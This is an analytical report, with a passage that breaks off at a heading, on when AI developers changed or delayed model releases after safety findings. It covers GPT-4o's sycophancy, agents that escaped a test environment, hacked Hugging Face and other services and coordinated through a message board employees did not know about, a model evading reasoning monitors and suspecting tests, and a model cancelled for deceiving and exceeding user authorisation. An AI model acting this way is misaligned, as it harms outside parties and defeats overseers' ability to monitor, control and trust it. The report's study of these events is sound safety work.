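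The April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users. Of the five cases, this one is the most informative about how a decision was made, because the developer described the decision, although the case did not involve a dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the rollout on 25 April and began reversing it three days later.

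Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests and let a small number of users try the update, and both sets of results looked good. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Some of them reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for a while but had no test for it in its release process.

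OpenAI then considered whether the testers' impressions alone were reason enough to hold back the update. It launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

OpenAI gave the user ratings too much weight. It had changed the model's training to reward responses that earned a thumbs-up, then used similar ratings to help judge whether the update was ready. It later concluded that the training change had probably made the model more agreeable. A model trained to please users will tend to get good ratings from them, so the ratings were poor evidence against the testers' doubts, which were vague but came from a different kind of check.

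In OpenAI's defence, such impressions are hard to act on. The newsletter Interconnects notes that models often seem strange during development, and that a developer may check hundreds of signals before a release. A company that stopped whenever an expert felt uneasy might never launch anything. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it has not disclosed how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless.

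OpenAI could have given the testers a few more days to work out what bothered them, rather than launching the update or withholding it indefinitely. The delay would have mattered little because nobody outside the company was waiting for an unannounced update. OpenAI later proposed something similar, an extra trial phase for volunteers, and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only a tester's judgement. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and false statements mostly to track progress.

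Microsoft may have made a similar choice in February 2023. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers before Bing Chat launched. The chatbot soon told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he was unhappily married. Microsoft has not published an account of its reasoning comparable to OpenAI's, so it is hard to tell whether its executives disbelieved the warning or accepted the risk.

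A more serious example came from training rather than a release. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI found that its models were exploiting shared systems, but responded too weakly.

### Why the known cases cannot give a rate

The Indian test took place in 2022, Kokotajlo described it publicly in 2024, and The New Yorker's investigation appeared in 2026. Without former employees willing to talk, outsiders might never have learned that the safety board had not approved the test. Under OpenAI's standard exit agreement, departing staff could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign and was prepared to give up about $1.7 million. OpenAI has said it never took back anyone's vested shares and would remove the clause. In 2024, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of AI companies also objected to broader confidentiality agreements, which let them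 raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address them.

The known cases probably overrepresent missing documents relative to rejected findings, because missing documents are easier to notice. Anyone could see that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card, and anyone who read the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking could see that it did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro. But the public usually learns that an executive overruled an evaluator only through a leak or an admission.

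Companies may also respond to findings without telling the public. If the tests of GPT-4o had gone badly in May 2024, OpenAI would have launched the earlier version under its fallback plan. The public would have seen a launch on the expected date and might never have known that test results had changed which version was released.

For these reasons, five cases cannot show how often developers disregard findings. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many times evaluators raised a serious concern, including about models that were never released, and what the company did each time. The total number of releases cannot replace the number of concerns in that calculation, because most of the models developers tested were below their thresholds, and releasing those models unchanged was usually reasonable.

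The cases do support the more limited conclusion that a fixed launch date can leave too little time to interpret a finding, and that a label such as "experimental" or "the same underlying model" can make a test or report seem unnecessary. A company can also give favourable numbers more weight than a tester's unease, even when the numbers are the weaker evidence. None of this requires an executive to knowingly release a dangerous model, which may be why people inside a company find it hard to notice at the time.

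## When have findings changed an AI release, and what made the difference?

Between May 2025 and September 2026, developers changed at least four major releases after worrying test results. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public. OpenAI delayed and restricted GPT-6 Astra, then cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. In all four cases the company had a fairly clear result before launch, whereas results for the releases that went ahead unchanged were missing or doubtful. But OpenAI's two decisions also followed a break-in by its own models, so it is hard to tell how much the test results alone influenced them.

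### Two earlier cases at Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its stricter ASL-3 protections, including filters that block help with a narrow range of weapons, because it could not rule out that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. It had not established that the model could do so, but in one of its trials, people who used the model to plan how to acquire such a weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. Few customers would notice the filters, so the company could act on an uncertain finding without giving up much.

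Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Opus 4, even inside the company, because it found that the model schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic linked much of this behavior to the version's readiness to follow harmful instructions, which it reduced with further training. Because Apollo had tested an unfinished model, its advice probably affected the training more than the launch.

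In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction. Executives can therefore act on a finding even when no written rule requires them to.

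### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym hacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers as part of its testing procedure. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the agents escaped the test environment and also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

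OpenAI staff said at a security conference on 5 August that the agents had worked together for months, leaving each other notes on a message board that employees did not know existed. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that keeping close track of agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI replied that it had always monitored its highest-risk work closely, but acknowledged that it had not monitored every training run or test in which models used tools.

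Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each project separately before letting it resume. It also began the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which covered some of Astra's training.

This response was much stronger than OpenAI's earlier one, when it caught models exploiting shared systems during training, patched the holes and carried on. In both cases, models had got around the limits of their environment. The main difference was that in July the models had attacked outside companies, and one of those companies was complaining in public.

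### Astra's 27 days

On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model that was not involved in the break-in. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

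| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and said its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
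| 3 September | Began releasing Astra, with its advanced cyber functions restricted |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra |

Part of the evidence that Astra was dangerous was its score of 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

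Outside test results were more mixed. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts, using different tests, had seen the model defeat a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI could have cited Irregular's results to justify classifying Astra as only High, and it deserves some credit for following the more alarming evidence.

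In a single post on 1 September, OpenAI said both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for Sol. OpenAI first released the model to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers initially received the advanced cyber functions.

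The safeguards also placed a burden on customers. OpenAI warned that they might stop legitimate tasks, including long-running work unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* points out that the restrictions would prevent some businesses and agencies from finding weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI accepted these drawbacks and said it expected the launch version to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted.

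### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is stricter than the steps OpenAI says it took with Astra. If a model has Critical cyber capability, the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI says it slowed Astra's development and paused parts of it, but let work continue wherever that work met the new security requirements.

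OpenAI announced a rewrite of this text on 18 August but does not appear to have revised it before the release. The definition of Critical that it applied on 1 September closely matches the 2025 wording, and neither that post nor the launch overview mentions a newer version.

A defender of OpenAI could point out that the halt applies only to a model that has reached the Critical threshold. Until 1 September the company had only failed to rule this out, so it may have acted sooner than the rule required. The halt also ends once OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards. By the time it restarted the large training run, it had required stronger isolation, encryption of the model's files and constant monitoring.

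On this reading, OpenAI probably complied with the wording of its framework. But the framework left the Critical standard to be written later, so OpenAI decided which safeguards were sufficient when it already had a finished product waiting. If OpenAI had published a standard in 2025, outsiders could have compared the safeguards with it, and it would have been much easier to tell whether Astra met it or OpenAI had written it to fit the product.

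### What did not stop the release

OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra was less likely to write down anything incriminating, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to commit sabotage. Monitoring was one of the main safeguards for the launch, so OpenAI was relying more on it just as the model's reasoning was becoming less informative.

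OpenAI had reasons to go ahead. Astra had mostly evaded monitors when testers told it to, and OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding coded messages in its reasoning. A monitor that also checks actions can catch a model whose reasoning looks innocent. Above all, Astra seemed less inclined to misbehave. OpenAI had turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into honeypots that tempted a model to attack the surrounding systems, as the agents had done in July. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did.

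Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, considered that zero a bad sign, because a model that never misbehaves when tempted may have learned to recognise tests. In simulations of ordinary work, Astra said 9.6% of the time that it suspected it was being tested, compared with 2.8% for Sol. He would have found a 50–75% drop in bad behaviour more reassuring than its complete disappearance. Isaac King objected that this attitude would make any number look bad.

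King has a point, because successful training should also lower the number towards zero. But good behaviour in a honeypot is still weak evidence, and OpenAI came close to accepting this when it revised the system card on 9 September, six days after the launch. The company explained how the honeypot test related to Astra's training and added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable. That caveat would have helped readers on launch day.

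Governments did not stop the release either. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that the company had gone through the standard testing process with the American government, which asked for no changes. The UK institute had not finished its tests.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

The cancelled model, GPT-6.1 Astra, may have come from the training run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August. The company had held back that run, and others for future versions of Astra, until it had stricter safety and security requirements. If so, the new requirements made training more secure but did not prevent the model from learning to deceive, which OpenAI discovered by testing the trained model.

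OpenAI had planned to use GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, from October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement, especially in handling tasks without human help. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it truthfully reported what it had done. The bad results were more serious because of the expected improvement, since someone who leaves a model to work alone for hours depends on it to do both.

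These findings were about the model's behaviour, whereas the finding that delayed GPT-6 Astra was about capability. OpenAI's framework lists deception under "Undermining Safeguards", one of several research categories that OpenAI studies but does not yet track with formal thresholds. If a model with High or Critical capabilities tends to deceive, OpenAI must show that its safeguards would still work. Under the framework, OpenAI therefore had a reason to worry about GPT-6.1 Astra but was not required to cancel it.

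Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the findings publicly, but her explanation does not establish who first raised them or whether anyone argued for a release. Under OpenAI's decision procedure, the chief executive or someone he designated had the final say. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) describes the decision to scrap Astra 6.1 as seemingly unilateral and credits OpenAI for it, but objects that a private company should not make such decisions alone.

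The timing was awkward for OpenAI because its annual developer event, DevDay, was the next day and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models. But the company still had several new models to sell. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, had come out the week before.

OpenAI also kept most of its investment in the model. It said it would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the failings, so it gave up only a launch and some weeks of sales. In that respect the cancellation resembled a delay followed by retraining, although OpenAI could not have known in September how long the repairs would take.

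OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on "blocker deception", so OpenAI was still examining deception when it launched GPT-6.2. A better score there would be encouraging but would not prove that OpenAI had fixed the cause. At the time of the cancellation, Barez told the Science Media Centre that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily address the underlying issue. He wanted evidence that any improvement held outside those tests.

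### Why did OpenAI act?

OpenAI presents the Astra delay as its framework working as intended. The company had described the danger in advance, and when its tests detected signs of it, OpenAI announced the result within a day and then strengthened its safeguards. It had prepared similarly in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold in biology. This account fits the Astra delay well but is less convincing for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled although no threshold required it to, and for the training pause, which OpenAI has described as a measure to harden its systems after the Hugging Face incident.

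The incident may have persuaded OpenAI's leaders to act when tests alone would not have. On 18 August the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the break-in had underscored their urgency. That is a fairly weak denial. OpenAI's change in behaviour resembles the FBI's after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, when the bureau went back to an informant it had stopped using. By September OpenAI also faced a newer embarrassment because its agents had accessed Australian government medical data. Jackson criticises the company for apparently taking weeks to tell officials.

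Anthropic's behaviour in August suggests that an incident isn't enough to prompt a pause. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to Axios. But it did not announce a similar pause, arguing that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. Anthropic may have been right, or its incidents may have been less serious, but leaders at the two companies drew different lessons from similar events.

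OpenAI also had relatively little to lose by acting. It already had a programme that gave approved defenders more access than the public, so it could sell most of Astra's abilities while withholding the most dangerous ones. It had not announced a release date for Astra, so a delay broke no promise to customers. The direct expense of the incident was also small for a company of its size. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The lost research time may have mattered more. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had involved "great cost and delays", but gave no figure.

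Some people suspect OpenAI of seeking publicity, as critics often do when AI companies warn of danger. OpenAI cited its training pause as evidence that it was "pacing" development, a term AI companies had recently adopted in a joint public letter. Jackson expected the accusation of publicity-seeking but doubted it, partly because investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. The Wall Street Journal also reported the cancellation before OpenAI confirmed it. Companies normally announce favourable news themselves, although a leak can be deliberate.

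Fear of lawsuits or new laws is a more plausible explanation. In July, members of Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in response to the break-in, according to *OpenAI tightens controls*, posted by Rep. Lieu's office. California's fines for breaking a safety framework are too small to explain why OpenAI would give up a major launch. But if GPT-6.1 Astra had harmed a customer, OpenAI would have had to explain in court why it released a model that its own tests had found more deceptive than the last one. That risk is a reason to expect OpenAI to act, but there is no direct evidence that it influenced the decision.

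For GPT-6 Astra, the most convincing explanation combines several of these. The tests identified which abilities to restrict, the incident probably made leaders more willing to accept a delay, and limited access reduced what they had to give up. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the recent launch of a good alternative probably mattered more. A developer cancelling a launch it had already announced, with no recent incident and no other new product, would be much better evidence that testing alone can change a release decision.

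### How do these releases differ from the unchanged ones?

The next table compares the four changed releases with the five that went ahead unchanged. A finding counts as specific if it described the problem clearly enough to suggest how the company could respond. The ratings are judgements based on public evidence, and some could reasonably be different.

| Release | Specific finding? | Available in time? | Recent serious incident? | Affordable response? |
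|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Changed** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4 | Partly: danger in one area that tests could not rule out | Yes | No | Yes: narrow filters |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Yes: skill at exploiting flaws | Yes | None known | Yes: limited access |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes: attacks on hardened software | Yes | Yes | Yes: delay and limited access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes: worse than its predecessor on two tests | Yes | Yes | Mostly: lost a launch but kept the base model |
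| **Unchanged** | | | | |
| GPT-4 in Bing, India | No | No | No | Yes: wait for the review |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | None published | No | No | Yes: run or publish the tests |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | No: nothing alarming reported | Barely | No | Yes: launch the earlier version |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes: early-warning level in cybersecurity | Unclear | No | Yes: publish first or wait |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No: testers felt it was slightly off | Yes | No | Yes: wait a few days |

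In all nine cases, the company could respond to the finding without great loss, so this cannot explain why some releases changed and others did not. It may still be necessary for a release to change. Few companies have had to choose between releasing a product despite a frightening finding and losing their only important product, and nobody should assume that they would do what OpenAI did in September 2026.

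Findings have also changed releases without a recent incident. Anthropic acted on Opus 4 and Mythos Preview without one, although both responses let it keep earning money from the model or use it to help important partners. OpenAI's more expensive decisions, to stop some training and to abandon a launch, both followed an incident. With so few cases this could be a coincidence, but it's plausible that executives need more than a test result before they give up something valuable.

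The specificity and timing of findings best match whether a release changed. The developer had a reasonably specific finding before launch in every release that changed, and did not clearly have one in any release that stayed the same. This agrees with Dahl's argument that leaders need a precise warning. The two GPT models that OpenAI judged on behaviour illustrate this. In April 2025, its testers could say only that an update to GPT-4o felt wrong, and the company overruled them. In September 2026, OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Astra with a model it had just released on two specific aspects of behaviour, and cancelled the launch.

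After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and it did so with GPT-6.1 Astra. This rule, which the company adopted after an embarrassing mistake, may therefore explain part of the difference, along with the quality of the later evidence.

The comparison may make developers look more responsive than they are, because the public seldom learns of findings that executives rejected. The models also became more dangerous over time. Three of the four changed releases are from 2026, while four of the five unchanged ones are older. Developers may have acted on the findings about Mythos Preview and Astra mainly because these models could do far more harm than GPT-4o. If so, equally good evidence about a weaker model might not have changed its release.

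## Do fixed thresholds, dissent channels and devil's advocates keep warnings influential?

A developer cannot know how persuasive its next alarming finding will be, but it can decide beforehand who must hear it and what must happen next. Some AI companies have promised to stop when a model crosses a fixed threshold. Governments have relied more on people, for example by appointing official sceptics, letting analysts record their dissent, or giving someone the job of issuing warnings. Most of these designs have helped at least once, but most have also failed in ways an AI company could easily repeat.

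### How a fixed threshold is supposed to work

An "if-then commitment" is a promise of the form "if the model can do X, we stop until safeguard Y is in place". The developer makes it before a finished product is waiting for release. When the test results arrive, executives should then only have to ask whether the model can do X, without deciding again how much risk is worth taking. The promise mainly helps with the last of the five steps, acting on a finding the decision-maker already believes.

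A public promise also changes what an executive stands to lose. In the earlier illustration, a developer that would bear $4 billion of the harm and pay $1 billion for a delay gained by waiting only if the chance of danger was above 25%. If releasing the model would also break a promise and cost the company $500 million in lost trust, the threshold falls to 12.5%, so a chief executive who puts the danger at 19% should wait. But if safeguard Y takes years to build and the delay costs $20 billion, the company loses more by waiting even if the danger is certain. Such promises should therefore work best when keeping them is fairly cheap.

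### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. It paired capability thresholds with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In May 2025 Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate protections.

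The promise always had an exception, which GovAI traces through successive versions. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing recklessly towards an imminent catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections, which was much more likely. Anthropic said it would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

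Anthropic's policy did get the company to do difficult work. Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent these policies and later led Anthropic's rewrite, credits it with the filters that make the company's models hard to jailbreak for help with biological and chemical weapons. Researchers prioritized the filters largely because the policy required them. Other staff had to run them on live products, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and make sure partners selling the models used them too. Karnofsky thinks that without a company-wide target, only some teams would have cared about this. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

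On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the implied promise to pause. It kept its existing protections, including ASL-3, but turned the requirement for much stronger security, able to resist hackers working for a state, into a recommendation for the whole industry. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to begin with strong future safeguards that it could weaken if rivals did not match them, but now begins with weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

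### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic's main public reason for easing its safety restrictions was competition from less careful rivals. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in making unilateral commitments when "competitors are blazing ahead".

The second reason is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed the next threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. The company's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build defences against state-backed attackers by then without pausing, possibly for years. He felt that the requirement was harming the company's assessment of risk.

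Rovner's model of politicisation would predict this when a finding is hard to ignore. A fixed threshold can thus protect the final decision while putting more pressure on the people who interpret the tests.

Karnofsky also thinks that he and others overestimated how clearly tests would show when a model had become dangerous. More than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution, and despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. A company that paused when the evidence first became unclear might wait a long time for an answer. Karnofsky expected that if Anthropic paused alone, it would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff.

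Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a strong financial interest in its success. His account of the incentives is still plausible, partly because he is describing the failure of a design he had promoted himself.

GovAI's researchers initially disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they considered the best of the three.

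They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A long report that admits to high risk and defends the release probably attracts much less public scrutiny than breaking a well-known promise. They also listed promises Anthropic could have made without giving up much, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before deploying models above a certain capability. This is a better criticism than a general complaint about losing the commitment to pause, because competition does not explain why Anthropic left out these promises.

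### What the critics said

Some critics replied that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to break it, and that people had made career decisions because of it. In their view, everyone expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards as it learned more, but few expected it to remove the promise to stop. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise, although he had always expected exceptions and large revisions. The critics have the stronger argument, because a company that lets people rely on a firm promise can't later excuse itself by citing less prominent qualifications.

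Critics also objected to the argument about careless rivals, because a developer that goes ahead whenever its least careful rival does is no longer very cautious. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic can still reduce risk in many ways without stopping. That is true, but those measures are not enough if the only adequate response to a finding is to stop.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety but decides for itself what counts as one. He concluded that the policy contains no hard commitments. This goes slightly too far, since Anthropic does promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections and to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, though it could rewrite those promises too.

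The broadest criticism came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the signatories wrote that Anthropic "has quietly weakened its safety pledges" while racing to build AI that improves itself. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Center specifically cited the February change. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had signed by 24 November.

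Anthropic announced the February change and defended it at length, so "quietly" is an unfair description. The word better describes how the company dropped its promise to define ASL-4. The number of signatures is also weak evidence of how many people wanted the pause promise back, because some signatories were accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible and presumably never liked the promise.

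Dario Amodei had already defended the new policy in October, replying to Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his defence as a need for flexibility. Amodei also listed safety decisions that had been expensive for Anthropic, including the delay of Mythos. Those decisions are evidence of good intentions, but an if-then commitment is meant for cases where they may not be enough.

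### Can a rule bind the company that wrote it?

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The same two executives decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development can continue, so the people a pause would constrain can also propose removing it. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, which prevents secret changes but allows one on the day of a launch.

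The law constrains developers less than it may seem to. California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but lets them change the frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification. Anthropic has also written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, so its more ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy is mostly voluntary.

Such a rule cannot force a company to stop. Karnofsky says it never needed to, because a company will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it has publicly linked to safety. The jailbreak filters are evidence for his view, and so is a goal from Anthropic's new safety roadmap, which the company calls non-binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated method of finding jailbreaks.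 The method had to match or exceed the combined results of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic set this goal and graded its own work, so the example is encouraging but modest evidence.

Anthropic announced no pause during the 29 months when its policy implied one, then announced two within ten months of dropping it. In the week of 31 August 2026, the company disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that this followed two incidents disclosed in late July, one of them in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. On 30 November, Anthropic announced the six-week delay, which Amodei said he could extend "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic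 announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

These pauses do not establish that executives' judgement works better than a written rule, because the models of 2026 were much more capable and the first pause followed real attacks. The second came 12 days after the critics' statement, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. A delay that investors reward is weak evidence of what the company would do if they punished one.

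Outsiders also could not have predicted either pause from the policy. In the July version, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its commitments do not cover. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the training pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI but told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable decisions instead of ad hoc ones. Anthropic plans a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The framework could restore some predictability if it names conditions for slowing down.

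A rule that a company can rewrite is still useful as a record of what the company committed to and when. Critics could question Anthropic's May 2025 change to its security rules only because the old wording was public and specific enough to compare with the new wording.

Thresholds also don't cover dangers that nobody listed. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking, which had no threshold in the company's policy, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for deception, which had no threshold either. In two of the four cases where a bad finding changed a release, the change therefore depended on someone's judgement.

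### Israel's official sceptics

Thresholds are little help if everyone who interprets the evidence shares the same mistaken belief, as Israel's intelligence officers did in 1973. Israeli military intelligence afterwards set up a review unit to prevent this. The unit's informal name, *ipcha mistabra*, is an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely".

Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of military intelligence's research division, described the unit in 2007. Its officers, who were experienced and respected by other analysts, criticised the division's reports and wrote papers arguing for the opposite conclusion. They also examined sudden changes for the worse that nobody in the defence establishment expected. Their papers went directly to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers. Separately, any analyst could write a "different opinion"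 memo disagreeing with their own department.

The unit appeared well designed. It had talented staff, independence and a way to bypass middle managers that Lieutenant Siman-Tov had lacked in 1973. According to Israeli press reports, its head used that route in September 2023 to question the belief that Hamas was deterred and to warn that the group might escalate. The army did not change its assessment or strengthen the border.

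The unit therefore seems to have done its job, but senior officers did not believe its warning. One explanation is that the warning was too general. The papers reportedly challenged an assumption about Hamas's intentions, while other officers had the detailed evidence, namely the attack plan and the report of a rehearsal. Both would have been harder to dismiss if someone had put them together.

The unit's role may also have weakened its message. A warning is evidence of danger only if it is more likely when the danger is real. If a devil's advocate would have challenged the official view whether or not Hamas was planning an attack, the challenge itself was not evidence of an attack. The arguments in it could be, but busy officials may not study arguments from someone whose job is to disagree. Betts had worried in 1978 that devil's advocacy would become a ritual in this way.

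### Does it matter whether the dissenter means it?

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and two colleagues published an experiment in 2001 in which small groups discussed a personal injury claim while one member defended a minority position on compensation. In some groups this person seemed to believe the position, while in others everyone knew that the person was playing devil's advocate.

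The researchers compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The other group members either did not know the advocate's real opinion, knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, or knew that the advocate privately agreed with the majority. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better ideas for resolving the problem than groups with any of the three advocates, even the one known to believe the assigned position. People may find it easier to treat disagreement as an exercise once they know that someone is playing a role.

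A second experiment by Nemeth's team, also from 2001, examined people's thoughts after they heard the dissent. Those who faced a devil's advocate mainly came up with more reasons for their original opinion, whereas sincere dissent led people to consider both sides. Appointing a devil's advocate might therefore make a group more confident without making it more accurate, since its members can tell themselves that they have heard the other side.

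Other studies have found more benefit from devil's advocates. In 1986, David Schweiger and colleagues found that groups of business students with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, although the consensus groups were happier with the process and more willing to accept the decision. In 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied about 200 employees and managers who chose what to read before a business decision. Groups whose members really disagreed at the start were better at avoiding one-sided information than groups with an appointed advocate. An appointed advocate is probably better than unanimous agreement, but a poor substitute for someone who actually objects.

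These were short discussions among people with little at stake. They do not show what happens when the same sincere dissenter objects every month for two years, or when accepting the objection would delay a product worth billions of dollars. In July 2023, the Unit 8200 analyst's superior dismissed her scenario even though she was sincere.

The experiments suggest an easy change to an AI company's release meetings. The chair could find out beforehand who has doubts about the launch and invite that person to explain them, instead of asking a volunteer to argue against it. This works only if employees feel safe admitting their doubts.

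### Dissenting footnotes

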